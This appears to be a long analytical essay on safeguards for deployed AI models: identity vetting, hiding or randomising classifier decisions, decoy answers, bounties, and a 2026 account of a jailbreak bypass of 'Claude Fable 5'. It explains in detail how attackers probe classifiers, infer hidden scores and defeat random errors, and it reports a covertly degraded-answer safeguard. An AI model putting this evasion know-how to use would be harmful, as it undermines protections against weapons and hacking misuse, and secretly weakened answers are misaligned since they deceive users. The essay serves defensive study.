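Some people refuse to hand over identity documents. In the October 2025 forum post *Tell HN*, the user retube complained that OpenAI asked for personal data only after retube had paid for credits, and then refused a refund. The user planned to switch to DeepSeek. If many people do this, identity checks could move traffic to companies with weaker safeguards. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* also expects some users to leave and argues that simple questions don't need such strong checks.

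Anthropic replies that it asks for ID only in a few situations and doesn't use it to train models. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal. These promises limit what Anthropic does with the data, but the images could still be stolen from Persona. Asking for ID only when someone wants a sensitive capability or has been flagged several times would at least spare most users that risk.

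Identity checks and vetting also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Some lack an accepted document or live in a country where the service isn't available. In an October 2026 version of its programme's help page, Anthropic said that it also considers an organisation's legal environment and takes more care with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Even skilled independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access. Anthropic says that ordinary models still help with tasks such as reviewing code, and that independent researchers and volunteers who maintain public software can apply for Defense Access. It aims to decide their applications within two days.

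When many people share an account, one person's misuse can cut off an entire company. A developer complained in *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI shuts developers off for what their users ask. OpenAI says that if a developer has given each user a separate label, it may respond to suspected hacking by suspending only the user responsible, after warnings and human review. Developers can scramble the labels so that OpenAI never sees a name. But a dishonest developer could invent a new label after every block, so OpenAI still needs to be able to ban the whole organisation.

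Researchers are especially likely to trigger a ban because their normal work can look like an attack. One security researcher quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* said that even asking for a code review set off the safeguards. Vetting is supposed to solve this, but it can fail too. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user reports losing approved access because of a fault that OpenAI acknowledged, then failing the new identity check. Another user, in *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, had waited more than 14 days for an answer to an appeal, though Google had promised one within two business days. These reports are one-sided and don't show how common such mistakes are. Still, an honest researcher with one verified identity may lose access for weeks, while an attacker with thousands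 of accounts can switch to another.

People who test the classifiers need a different kind of permission from people who want help with security work. Anthropic has a programme on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. But the researchers have to find a jailbreak first, and their failed attempts look much like a criminal's. Exempting testers' accounts from bans, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for UK AISI, avoids this problem for testers the company already knows and trusts.

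## Hiding, delaying or blurring the classifier's answer

An attacker whose account is banned still keeps what they learned while using it. A company can also make each query less informative by withholding details of the classifier's decision, delaying the consequences or adding random errors. But honest users want the same information, often because the classifier has blocked them by mistake.

### Scores and layers

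The simplest measure is to withhold scores like those Proofpoint put in its email headers. Ordinary chatbot users lose almost nothing, since few would know how to use a score such as 0.93. Developers lose a little more, because a company whose product keeps setting off a classifier can't see whether its latest changes are helping. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers worked without any scores, so withholding them slows an attacker's search but doesn't prevent it.

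Hiding which layer blocked a query makes attacks harder. McKenzie and colleagues got past their test system on 71% of harmful requests when they could tell which layer had blocked each attempt, and on 33% when they couldn't. In the second case, however, they also developed the attack on a substitute system and used about 3% as much computing, so the gap doesn't show how much hiding the layer helped on its own.

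The researchers recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the language model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. Response times can also reveal which layer refused, because a request that fails the first check comes back sooner. The researchers would therefore run every request through all the stages, which uses compute on answers that nobody will see. Identical refusals also leave honest users to guess what to do next. Someone the model refused might get help by explaining their purpose, while someone a classifier blocked may need a different model or vetted access.

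Anthropic, by contrast, gives users information about which classifier blocked a request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the developer interface already named the classifier behind a block when Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. In the Claude apps, a notice names the model that answered in Fable 5's place. Anthropic currently sends flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, so users can roughly infer from the model's name which classifier flagged the request.

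### Delayed consequences

A company can block a dangerous answer immediately but wait before banning the account. The delay hides little from a user who sees every block, but it hides more if some flags are silent, for example because a monitor reviews conversations afterwards. In that case, an attacker who sends 1,000 queries a day and is banned after a week has 7,000 queries that might have caused the ban.

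Companies that run online games often delay banning cheaters. They collect evidence for weeks and then ban many accounts at once, so that sellers of cheating software can't easily work out which version or feature led to the bans. Meanwhile, honest players have to put up with the cheaters until the next round of bans.

Facebook went further and hid that it had responded at all. *Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the contest with spammers and phishers as a cycle. First the attack runs unnoticed. Then Facebook notices it and prepares a response. Once the response is in place, the attack stops working, but the attacker may not realise this for some time. Finally the attacker notices and looks for a way around the response.

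Facebook wanted to shorten the first half of the cycle and lengthen the second. One way to lengthen the second half was to hide a suspected phishing account's messages from everyone except that account. A phisher who checked the account would think the attack was still running. Facebook also preferred to detect attacks by features that are hard to change, such as internet addresses, rather than by wording.

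This trick depends on the attacker and the victim being different people. A phisher needs a message to reach someone else, and Facebook controls what that person sees. Someone who asks a chatbot for weapons instructions reads the answer themselves, so the company can't withhold it without their noticing. The trick also harms people whom Facebook suspects by mistake. They may keep writing to friends who never see the messages, without knowing there is anything to complain about.

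Delaying a ban also lets the attacker send more queries from each account. In the earlier example of a 660,000-query search, a seven-day delay cut the number of accounts needed from 33,000 to fewer than 100. To justify the delay, a company would have to believe that hiding the cause of a ban hinders the attacker more than the extra queries per account help.

### The arithmetic of random errors

Another option is to make the classifier's answers unreliable. Suppose that each answer is wrong with probability $p$, where $p$ is less than ½, and that the errors are fresh each time, so the same query can pass now and fail a minute later. An attacker can send the query $n$ times and go with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the majority is wrong:

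$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2n\left(\frac{1}{2}-p\right)^2}$$

To be 99% sure, the attacker needs the right-hand side to be at most 0.01, which means

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2\left(\frac{1}{2}-p\right)^2}$$

This gives 15 repeats for $p=0.1$ and 231 for $p=0.4$. An exact calculation gives smaller numbers because the inequality is conservative. The last column shows how many of 10 million harmless queries the errors would block.

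| Chance of a wrong answer | Repeats that guarantee 99% | Repeats actually needed | Harmless queries blocked |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 15 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.25 | 37 | 19 | 2,500,000 |
| 0.4 | 231 | about 130 | 4,000,000 |

Even the error rates in the first row would be intolerable. The classifier would block one harmless query in ten, 200 times the rate at which Anthropic's newer system flagged real traffic. It would also let through one plainly harmful request in ten, so an attacker could resend the same request until it succeeded, without searching for a way around the classifier.

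The company could avoid this by randomly blocking some queries that the classifier cleared, while never passing one that it flagged. But then a single pass shows the attacker that the classifier cleared the query. If the company blocks 10% of cleared queries, an attacker with a working jailbreak has a 99% chance of seeing it pass at least once in two tries. Even if the company blocks 40%, six tries are enough.

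Repeating queries gets expensive in a long search. If UK AISI had needed to send each of its 660,000 queries 15 times, the cost would have risen from $330 to about $5,000, and sending each one 231 times would have cost about $76,000. A search designed for unreliable answers would need fewer repeats, because it could save them for the results that matter most. But repeats also produce more flags, so random errors help a company more if it bans accounts.

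### Errors that stay the same

Repeating a query helps an attacker only if the classifier's errors are random each time. A company can instead fix the error for each input, for instance by using a secret key to calculate from the text itself whether to reverse the decision. The same text then always gets the same answer, so an attacker who sends it 231 times learns no more about whether that answer is right than one who sends it once.

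The attacker can get around this by rewording the request. Each version has its own independent error, so if 20 versions would all normally get the same decision, the majority answer is again informative. This is harder than sending the same request 20 times, because the versions may differ in ways that affect the classifier's decision. Sequence monitoring is also designed to detect many near-copies.

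Fixed errors are worse for honest users in one respect, because a fixed error blocks the same harmless request every time, while a user can get past a fresh error by trying again. Fixed errors can also help attackers. If the company lets a harmful text through by mistake, the text will keep working, and whoever found it can share it. Changing the secret key every day would limit the damage, though it would also let a patient attacker collect a new answer to the same query each day.

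### Random errors only in doubtful cases

A less drastic approach is to add randomness only near the threshold. Suppose a classifier normally blocks everything that scores 0.9 or more. The company could instead pick a random threshold between 0.85 and 0.95 for each query. A harmless request that scores 0.3 would always pass, so most users would never notice.

Randomizing the threshold can give attackers information they didn't have before. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, a request that scores 0.91 and one that scores 0.999 are both blocked every time, so the attacker can't tell them apart. With the random threshold, the first passes 40% of the time and the second never does. By counting passes, the attacker can estimate scores the company is trying to hide.

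The company can choose the range so that the random threshold is never above 0.9. Any request that would have failed before then still fails, and the attacker gets this extra information only about requests that would have passed anyway. This produces more false positives among requests that score between the lowest possible threshold and 0.9, many of which will come from people such as toxicologists and security researchers.

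### Switching between two classifiers

A defender can also add randomness by choosing between different classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, asked when a defender should choose randomly between two classifiers. Let $q$ be the chance that the defender uses the first classifier on a given input, and $\Delta$ the share of inputs on which the two disagree.

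In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one classifier and finds an input that evades it. The attack always works if the defender happens to use that classifier. If the defender uses the other one, the attack works with probability $1-\Delta$. An attacker who targets the first classifier therefore succeeds with probability

$$q + (1-q)(1-\Delta) = 1-(1-q)\Delta$$

The attacker will target whichever classifier the defender uses more often, so the defender does best to use each half the time. If the classifiers disagree on a fraction $\Delta$ of inputs, the attacker then succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$. When $\Delta$ is 20%, the attacker succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 96% if the defender uses one classifier 80% of the time and 100% if the defender always uses the same one.

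The even split is best however accurate the two classifiers are, which Vorobeychik and Li found surprising. But accuracy limits how much the split helps, because two classifiers that are usually right usually agree. If each is wrong on 2% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 4%, so the attacker succeeds at least 98% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using bad classifiers to get more disagreement.

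They saw the same effect in tests on emails from the company Enron. They trained two spam filters on different features and switched between them at random, which made it harder for an attacker to train an accurate copy. With more training data, the filters became more alike and the advantage faded.

For indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad class of inputs instead of one carefully chosen input, the best plan is usually to use the more accurate classifier all the time. As one classifier becomes better than the other, the best plan tends to jump from using both equally often to using only the better one, rather than shifting gradually.

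A person searching for a way to get weapons instructions fits the targeted case, which seems to favour switching, but the model allows the attacker only one try. Suppose that an input evades one classifier and the other always catches it. If each classifier is used half the time, the attacker has a better than 99% chance of getting the input through at least once in seven tries. The model also assumes that the classifiers disagree about attackers' inputs as often as they do about ordinary ones. A jailbreak might fool both if they learned from similar examples, or only one if they work in very different ways.

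### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Instead of blocking a flagged request, a company can answer it with a weaker model without telling the user. The attacker then sees an ordinary answer and has to judge from its quality whether the classifier flagged the request. Honest users may rely on a worse answer without knowing that a better one was available.

Claude Fable 5 sends flagged requests to a less capable model and notifies the user. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests flagged by the classifiers for hacking and biology. A separate safeguard, for requests about developing the most advanced language models, was hidden from users. It made Fable's own answers less useful, for example by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic's original documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), said that this would "not be visible to the user" and would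 affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page document, but users couldn't tell when it applied to them. Complaints began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics included opponents of Anthropic's policies and AI safety experts who usually agree with the company. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, called the hidden restriction "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage".

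Anthropic gave in the next day and apologised. Its revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, confirms that requests flagged for frontier AI development now go to an Opus model, as flagged hacking and biology requests do. App users see which model answered. Developers who use Anthropic's interface directly get a block with a reason, unless they have set up automatic switching.

In a statement quoted in another post by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and still work, so it produces fewer false positives and can be released earlier. Anthropic concluded that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff" because users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why.

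There is a better case for hiding a classifier's decisions than the reaction suggests. If attackers can see where it blocks, the company has to block a wider range of requests to leave room for error, which affects more honest users. Anthropic warned of more false positives after the change. But a user who sees a mistaken block can complain, reword the request or use another model. A user who gets a quietly weakened answer can't do any of these, so the company can't learn from complaints how often it is wrong. The safeguard affected 3 requests in 10,000, but anyone who gets a poor answer may wonder whether it was deliberate.

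Anthropic has kept the notices since then. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the model's return after a 19-day suspension, the company again promised to tell users when it blocks a request. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the same visible switch for biology, now to Opus 5.

Anthropic has instead started charging for some blocked requests. At launch, it did not charge for requests that the classifiers blocked before any output. By September 2026, it was charging for them if they concerned biology, the development of competing models or attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It says it aims to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose these categories because they have few false positives. Attackers can still see the classifier's decision, but they now pay for each blocked attempt in these categories. Honest users also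 pay when the classifier blocks them by mistake, although this should be rare.

Automatic switching to the weaker model also happens to limit feedback. If a developer has set it up, then after a refusal Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This spares the developer from paying for another likely refusal, but the sender doesn't learn whether Fable's classifiers would have passed the new version. An attacker can avoid this by starting a new conversation.

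### Decoy answers

A decoy answer looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing dangerous. The aim is to make the attacker stop searching, or at least waste time checking the answer.

*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a system of this kind that defends against automated attacks. These attacks usually use a language model to judge whether each answer is harmful, and they can use ordinary refusals to improve the next attempt. When the system detects an attack, it writes an answer that is on topic and sounds harmful but isn't. Another model then checks whether the answer is likely to fool the attacker's judge. If the judge is fooled, the search ends with a useless result.

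*HoneyTrap* (2026) tries to keep the attacker busy instead. One part of the system gives vague, long-winded answers full of technical terms to make the attacker think they are getting closer. Another part monitors the conversation and adjusts the strategy.

Decoys make every apparent success doubtful. Suppose a search produces one real jailbreak for every 1,000 flagged queries, and the company answers every flagged query with a decoy. If the attacker's automatic judge detects 90% of the decoys, it still accepts 100 of them along with the real answer, so only one of the attacker's 101 apparent successes is genuine.

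Decoy answers cause an attacker more trouble when they are harder to check. Someone who asks for hacking code can run it against a test computer and throw out the decoys in minutes, but checking each answer about a biological weapon may take a laboratory, expert knowledge and weeks of work. Decoys are therefore more promising against biological misuse than against hacking, at least if the attacker isn't already an expert who can spot the mistakes.

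An experiment with computer code suggests that decoys can hinder even attackers who know about them. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested a defence called RedHerring, which plants fake weaknesses in a program to distract AI agents searching for real ones. One agent, based on the model Qwen3.8-Flash, was warned that the code might contain decoys. It still confirmed 37.2% fewer real weaknesses than an agent given the same warning and code without decoys. About 30% of the text it generated went into investigating the fakes.

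The agent also found fewer real weaknesses in code with no decoys after the warning, because it became suspicious of genuine ones. A company might therefore get some of the benefit just by announcing that it uses decoys. However, the experiment used fake weaknesses rather than fake chatbot answers, and a person with a specific goal may be more persistent than an agent looking for any weakness.

Decoys are the most dangerous of these methods for honest users. If a service with 10 million harmless queries a day gave decoys to the 0.05% it wrongly flagged, 5,000 queries a day would get a convincing but false answer. Some might come from doctors asking about poisons or engineers securing a water supply. A company could reduce this risk by using decoys only after strong evidence of an attack, such as hundreds of related flags. But it would still be lying to anyone it misjudged, and other users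 would have less reason to trust the answers they get.

### Is this security by obscurity?

Security engineers distrust "security by obscurity", meaning protection that lasts only as long as attackers don't know how a system works. One might object that hiding feedback is an example, because attackers can tell from the answer they get whether they succeeded, and so will learn what the company is hiding anyway.

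This applies mostly to successful attempts, because a company can't hide from an attacker that a dangerous answer got through unless it uses decoys or weakened answers. But most attempts in a search fail, and what an attacker learns from those failures often makes success possible. In Jain and colleagues' small experiment, only the attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies ever succeeded, although one success would have been enough for either group.

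A defence can also depend on a secret without relying on obscurity, just as a password still works when everyone knows how passwords work. An attacker who knows that a company draws random thresholds doesn't know the next one, and an attacker who knows about decoys still has to check each answer. Facebook's hidden messages come closer to relying on obscurity, because a phisher who knows about them can check from a second account that Facebook doesn't suspect.

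The objection is stronger when attackers can get their feedback elsewhere. Hiding the classifier's decisions does nothing against someone who practises on a similar system and sends only the finished attack. It also hinders outside researchers, who need good feedback to find weaknesses before criminals do. A company can give trusted testers the information it withholds from everyone else, but it then has to decide whom to trust.

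### The duty to give reasons

European law limits what some online services can hide from their users. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to explain certain restrictions to the people affected. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these include removing or demoting content, withholding payments and suspending accounts. The service must give its reasons by the date the restriction takes effect, if it knows how to contact the user.

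A platform that hid a suspected phisher's messages from everyone else would normally have to tell the phisher. Delayed bans fit the rule more easily, because the deadline for telling the user depends on when the restriction begins, not on when the platform first became suspicious. The platform has to explain the relevant facts and say whether it used automated tools, but it doesn't necessarily have to reveal a classifier's score.

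The law makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. Telling spammers why a message failed would help them fix the next one, and a service might have to send millions of explanations to fake accounts. The exception doesn't cover someone who uses thousands of fake accounts to search for a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, because those queries are deceptive and high-volume but not commercial.

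It is also unclear how far Article 17 applies to chatbots. Its content rules cover information that users provide, such as posts and videos, whereas a safety classifier often blocks an answer written by the company's own model. Suspending a customer's account looks more like the restrictions the article lists, but the article would apply only if the chatbot counts as a hosting service.

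## What has happened to deployed AI classifiers

The best-documented failure of a classifier in public use took Claude Fable 5 offline for most of June 2026. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too good at hacking to sell to everyone, so its case for selling Fable 5 to the public depended heavily on Fable's classifiers.

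Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement of 9 June, describes classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by collecting its answers). Testers hadn't found a universal jailbreak before the launch, although UK AISI had made progress towards one. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, but it hoped to make them so slow and costly to develop that it could catch attackers before they did much damage.

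### Three days on the market

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable's safeguards in the week of the launch. They gave it code with known security flaws and some in which they had planted new ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it helped when the researchers presented the work as an ordinary programming task. It identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

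*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the bypass became a government matter. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary. The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

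According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials then insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No AI company is known to have built such guardrails. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable at least to narrower jailbreaks. The company warned that recalling models over a "narrow potential jailbreak" would essentially stop all leading developers from releasing new models.

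### How serious was it?

The government worried about the capabilities of the model behind the classifier. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that other companies' models weren't national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that a prompt fix or pause would have prevented the controls. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official said Anthropic had released the model knowing someone could jailbreak it. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

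There is also a reasonable technical argument for concern. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could submit other people's code and learn its weak points from the repairs.

Anthropic replied that attackers could already do this elsewhere. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify them all. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. These results show that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they couldn't already get. They are weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because the same approach might also have let Fable find harder flaws.

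Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She argues in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the report should never have led to export controls. Defenders fix code and test the fixes every day, and she thinks a model that can't help them do this is worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, though Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the report. Outsiders therefore had to rely mostly on accounts from Anthropic, from an expert it had chosen, and from anonymous officials.

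The government also had grievances besides the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, partly because of a dispute over which foreign companies could use Mythos. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether national security was the real motive. The strength of the government's reaction is therefore poor evidence of how bad the bypass was.

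Other people said they had broken Fable too. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* covers a claim by Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, that involved hacking and chemistry. Anthropic said the posts didn't prove a real jailbreak. Screenshots can't settle this, because a dangerous-looking answer may be wrong or no better than a weaker model's.

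### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic describes the Amazon bypass as minor and says it only reached into Fable's safety margin. The classifier deliberately blocks the probably harmless requests in this margin so that only requests that look clearly safe pass.

Suppose that dangerous requests score at least 0.9 and a jailbreak lowers any request's score by 0.3. A dangerous request that scores 0.95 would drop to 0.65, so it would get through if the threshold were 0.8 but be blocked if it were 0.5. The jailbreak could still get a borderline request past the lower threshold by reducing its score from 0.6 to 0.3, but the attacker would gain little. However, the lower threshold would also block harmless requests that score between 0.5 and 0.8. Brückner and Scheffer's spam filter used its uneven margins for a similar purpose.

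In practice Anthropic sets the margin partly by deciding which kinds of request to block. A later post by Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block |
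| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Block many, allow the rest |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow |

Two of these groups are very hard to tell apart. Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't, but nobody knows which flaws a piece of code contains until someone has found them. A classifier therefore can't reliably determine the group from the request alone. The correct classification also changes over time, since a flaw that only Fable can find today may be easy for competing models to find in six months.

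Fable had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and some users complained. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, said, "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related," according to SC Media. Another researcher said that even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards, although Anthropic counts secure coding as benign.

At launch, the classifiers sent requests to the weaker model in just under 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.05% that Anthropic reported earlier for its probe-based system, because the earlier figure is for flagged traffic rather than sessions, which can contain many requests, and that system covered fewer subjects.

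A large margin also makes each flag weaker evidence against the person who triggered it. If one session in 20 contains a flag, most flagged users are probably doing nothing wrong, so Anthropic would need to base bans on something more specific, such as flags for clearly prohibited requests.

### The fix and its price

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique Amazon's researchers had used. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases and that the remaining cases may produce information too vague to help an attacker. It also says government researchers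 tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tried or how much they differed from Amazon's wording. An attacker would change the wording as soon as it stopped working. The test of Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters had the same limitation.

The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had written that nobody could fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. After Fable's return, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" for getting in defenders' way while their adversaries carried on. She seems to have been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders.

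### Narrowing the margin again

Over the following months, Anthropic mostly moved in the other direction:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests blocked, no figure given |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
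| 9 November | Fable 5.2 launches | 55% fewer requests blocked in early tests |

Fable had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. To block fewer harmless questions, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules remained off limits. Starting with a crude classifier and refining it later let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier, but biologists bore most of the burden of the early release.

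Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the November figure and Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. The drop in blocks can't confirm this. Suppose an old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, ten of them real attacks, and a new one blocks 450. Those 450 might include all ten attacks or only five. Distinguishing these cases would require a test with known attacks, preferably by people who adapt to the new classifier.

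Anthropic still reserves the less restricted version for organisations it has vetted, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's lower level of vetted access doesn't relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the June dispute was about words. The government heard that someone had jailbroken a very dangerous model, while Anthropic saw a small gap at the edge of a wide safety margin. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores each jailbreak on four measures:

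| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Speeds up even experts considerably |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | Already public |

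The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it, for example if there is no quick fix. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would seem to score zero. An official who believed it gave access to Mythos's special abilities would score it much higher. The scale would therefore have shown both sides that they disagreed about capability gain, which they could have tested, but it wouldn't have settled the argument.

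Since the scale measures gain against whatever else is available to an attacker, a jailbreak's score can fall while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have given an attacker something new. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Scoring this way is sensible for one flaw, but it could gradually loosen standards across the industry, with each company pointing to what the others' models already allow.

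A jailbreak's score can also jump. An automated attack like UK AISI's takes months to develop, so it would score low on discoverability at first, but it would get the full score as soon as someone published the finished program. A company that rates each jailbreak only once could miss this change.

### What bounties pay for

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its classifiers since before it deployed them. In 2024 it offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as biological weapons. Anthropic says a later programme offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that beat the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The top prize in the tests of its newer classifiers was $35,000.

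These prizes are small for the work involved. A single top prize of $35,000, spread over the 1,736 hours that red-teamers spent on the probe-based version, would come to about $20 an hour. The labour behind UK AISI's automated attack probably cost more than any of these prizes. Someone who could find such an attack might earn more by selling it, so bounties mainly attract people who are honest, curious or already employed to do this work.

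The terms also affect what people look for. These programmes paid for universal jailbreaks, because a method that works on many questions is the most dangerous kind. But the bypass that took Fable offline was narrow and would have earned nothing under those terms. Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 isn't limited to universal jailbreaks, though the announcement doesn't mention a payment.

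### How long a patch takes and how long it lasts

Amazon's researchers found their bypass after the launch on 9 June, and Anthropic knew about it by 12 June at the latest. The new classifier went into service on 1 July, so the fix took 19 to 22 days to deploy. Anthropic may have finished it sooner, since Fable's return also depended on the government. Customers could use the vulnerable version for only about three days because of the shutdown. Without the shutdown, anyone who knew the technique might have had three weeks to use it.

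For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to disable power grids or banks, Anthropic now promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It gives no deadline for less serious cases.

There is little public evidence about whether the Amazon bypass came back in another form. In other cases, the method that produced a jailbreak has sometimes still worked after a fix. For example, UK AISI's automated attack still worked on Anthropic's latest classifier when Anthropic's researchers reran it without monitoring across queries.

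The public accounts of the Amazon case also leave out how many attempts came between the one failed request and the one successful approach they describe. That number would matter most for judging how well the classifier resisted a search. Two attempts would suggest the classifier had an obvious gap, while 20,000 would suggest it was fairly strong.

### What nobody reports

The worst failures may leave no public trace. If someone uses a chatbot's instructions to break into a company, the victim may discover the break-in without learning that an AI model helped. Anthropic keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days to look for attacks like these, including ones spread over many requests. If the first evidence of an attack appears two months later, Anthropic will usually have deleted the relevant conversations.

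Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had disclosed to it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This covers only reported jailbreaks, and people who want to keep using a good jailbreak won't report it. Those who do report one are disproportionately people who had no harmful use for it.

There is a way to estimate how many jailbreaks remain unreported, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. Let two teams search separately, and suppose that they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ jailbreaks, with $m$ in common. The estimated total is

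$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 12 jailbreaks and the other finds 10, with three in common, the estimated total is 40. Together the teams have found 19, which leaves an estimated 21 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap. The method also requires a rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same, which is difficult to set when the same trick can be worded differently. But even a rough estimate would be more informative than a count of reports.

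Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic gave a precise figure for the share of Amazon-style requests it blocked but none for the additional harmless requests it blocked, though it presumably measured both. It published far more about this bypass than about most others, probably because the government had forced the model offline and customers wanted to know why. A jailbreak that a company finds and fixes quietly may never become public. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing, so officials may soon have a much fuller record than outside researchers.
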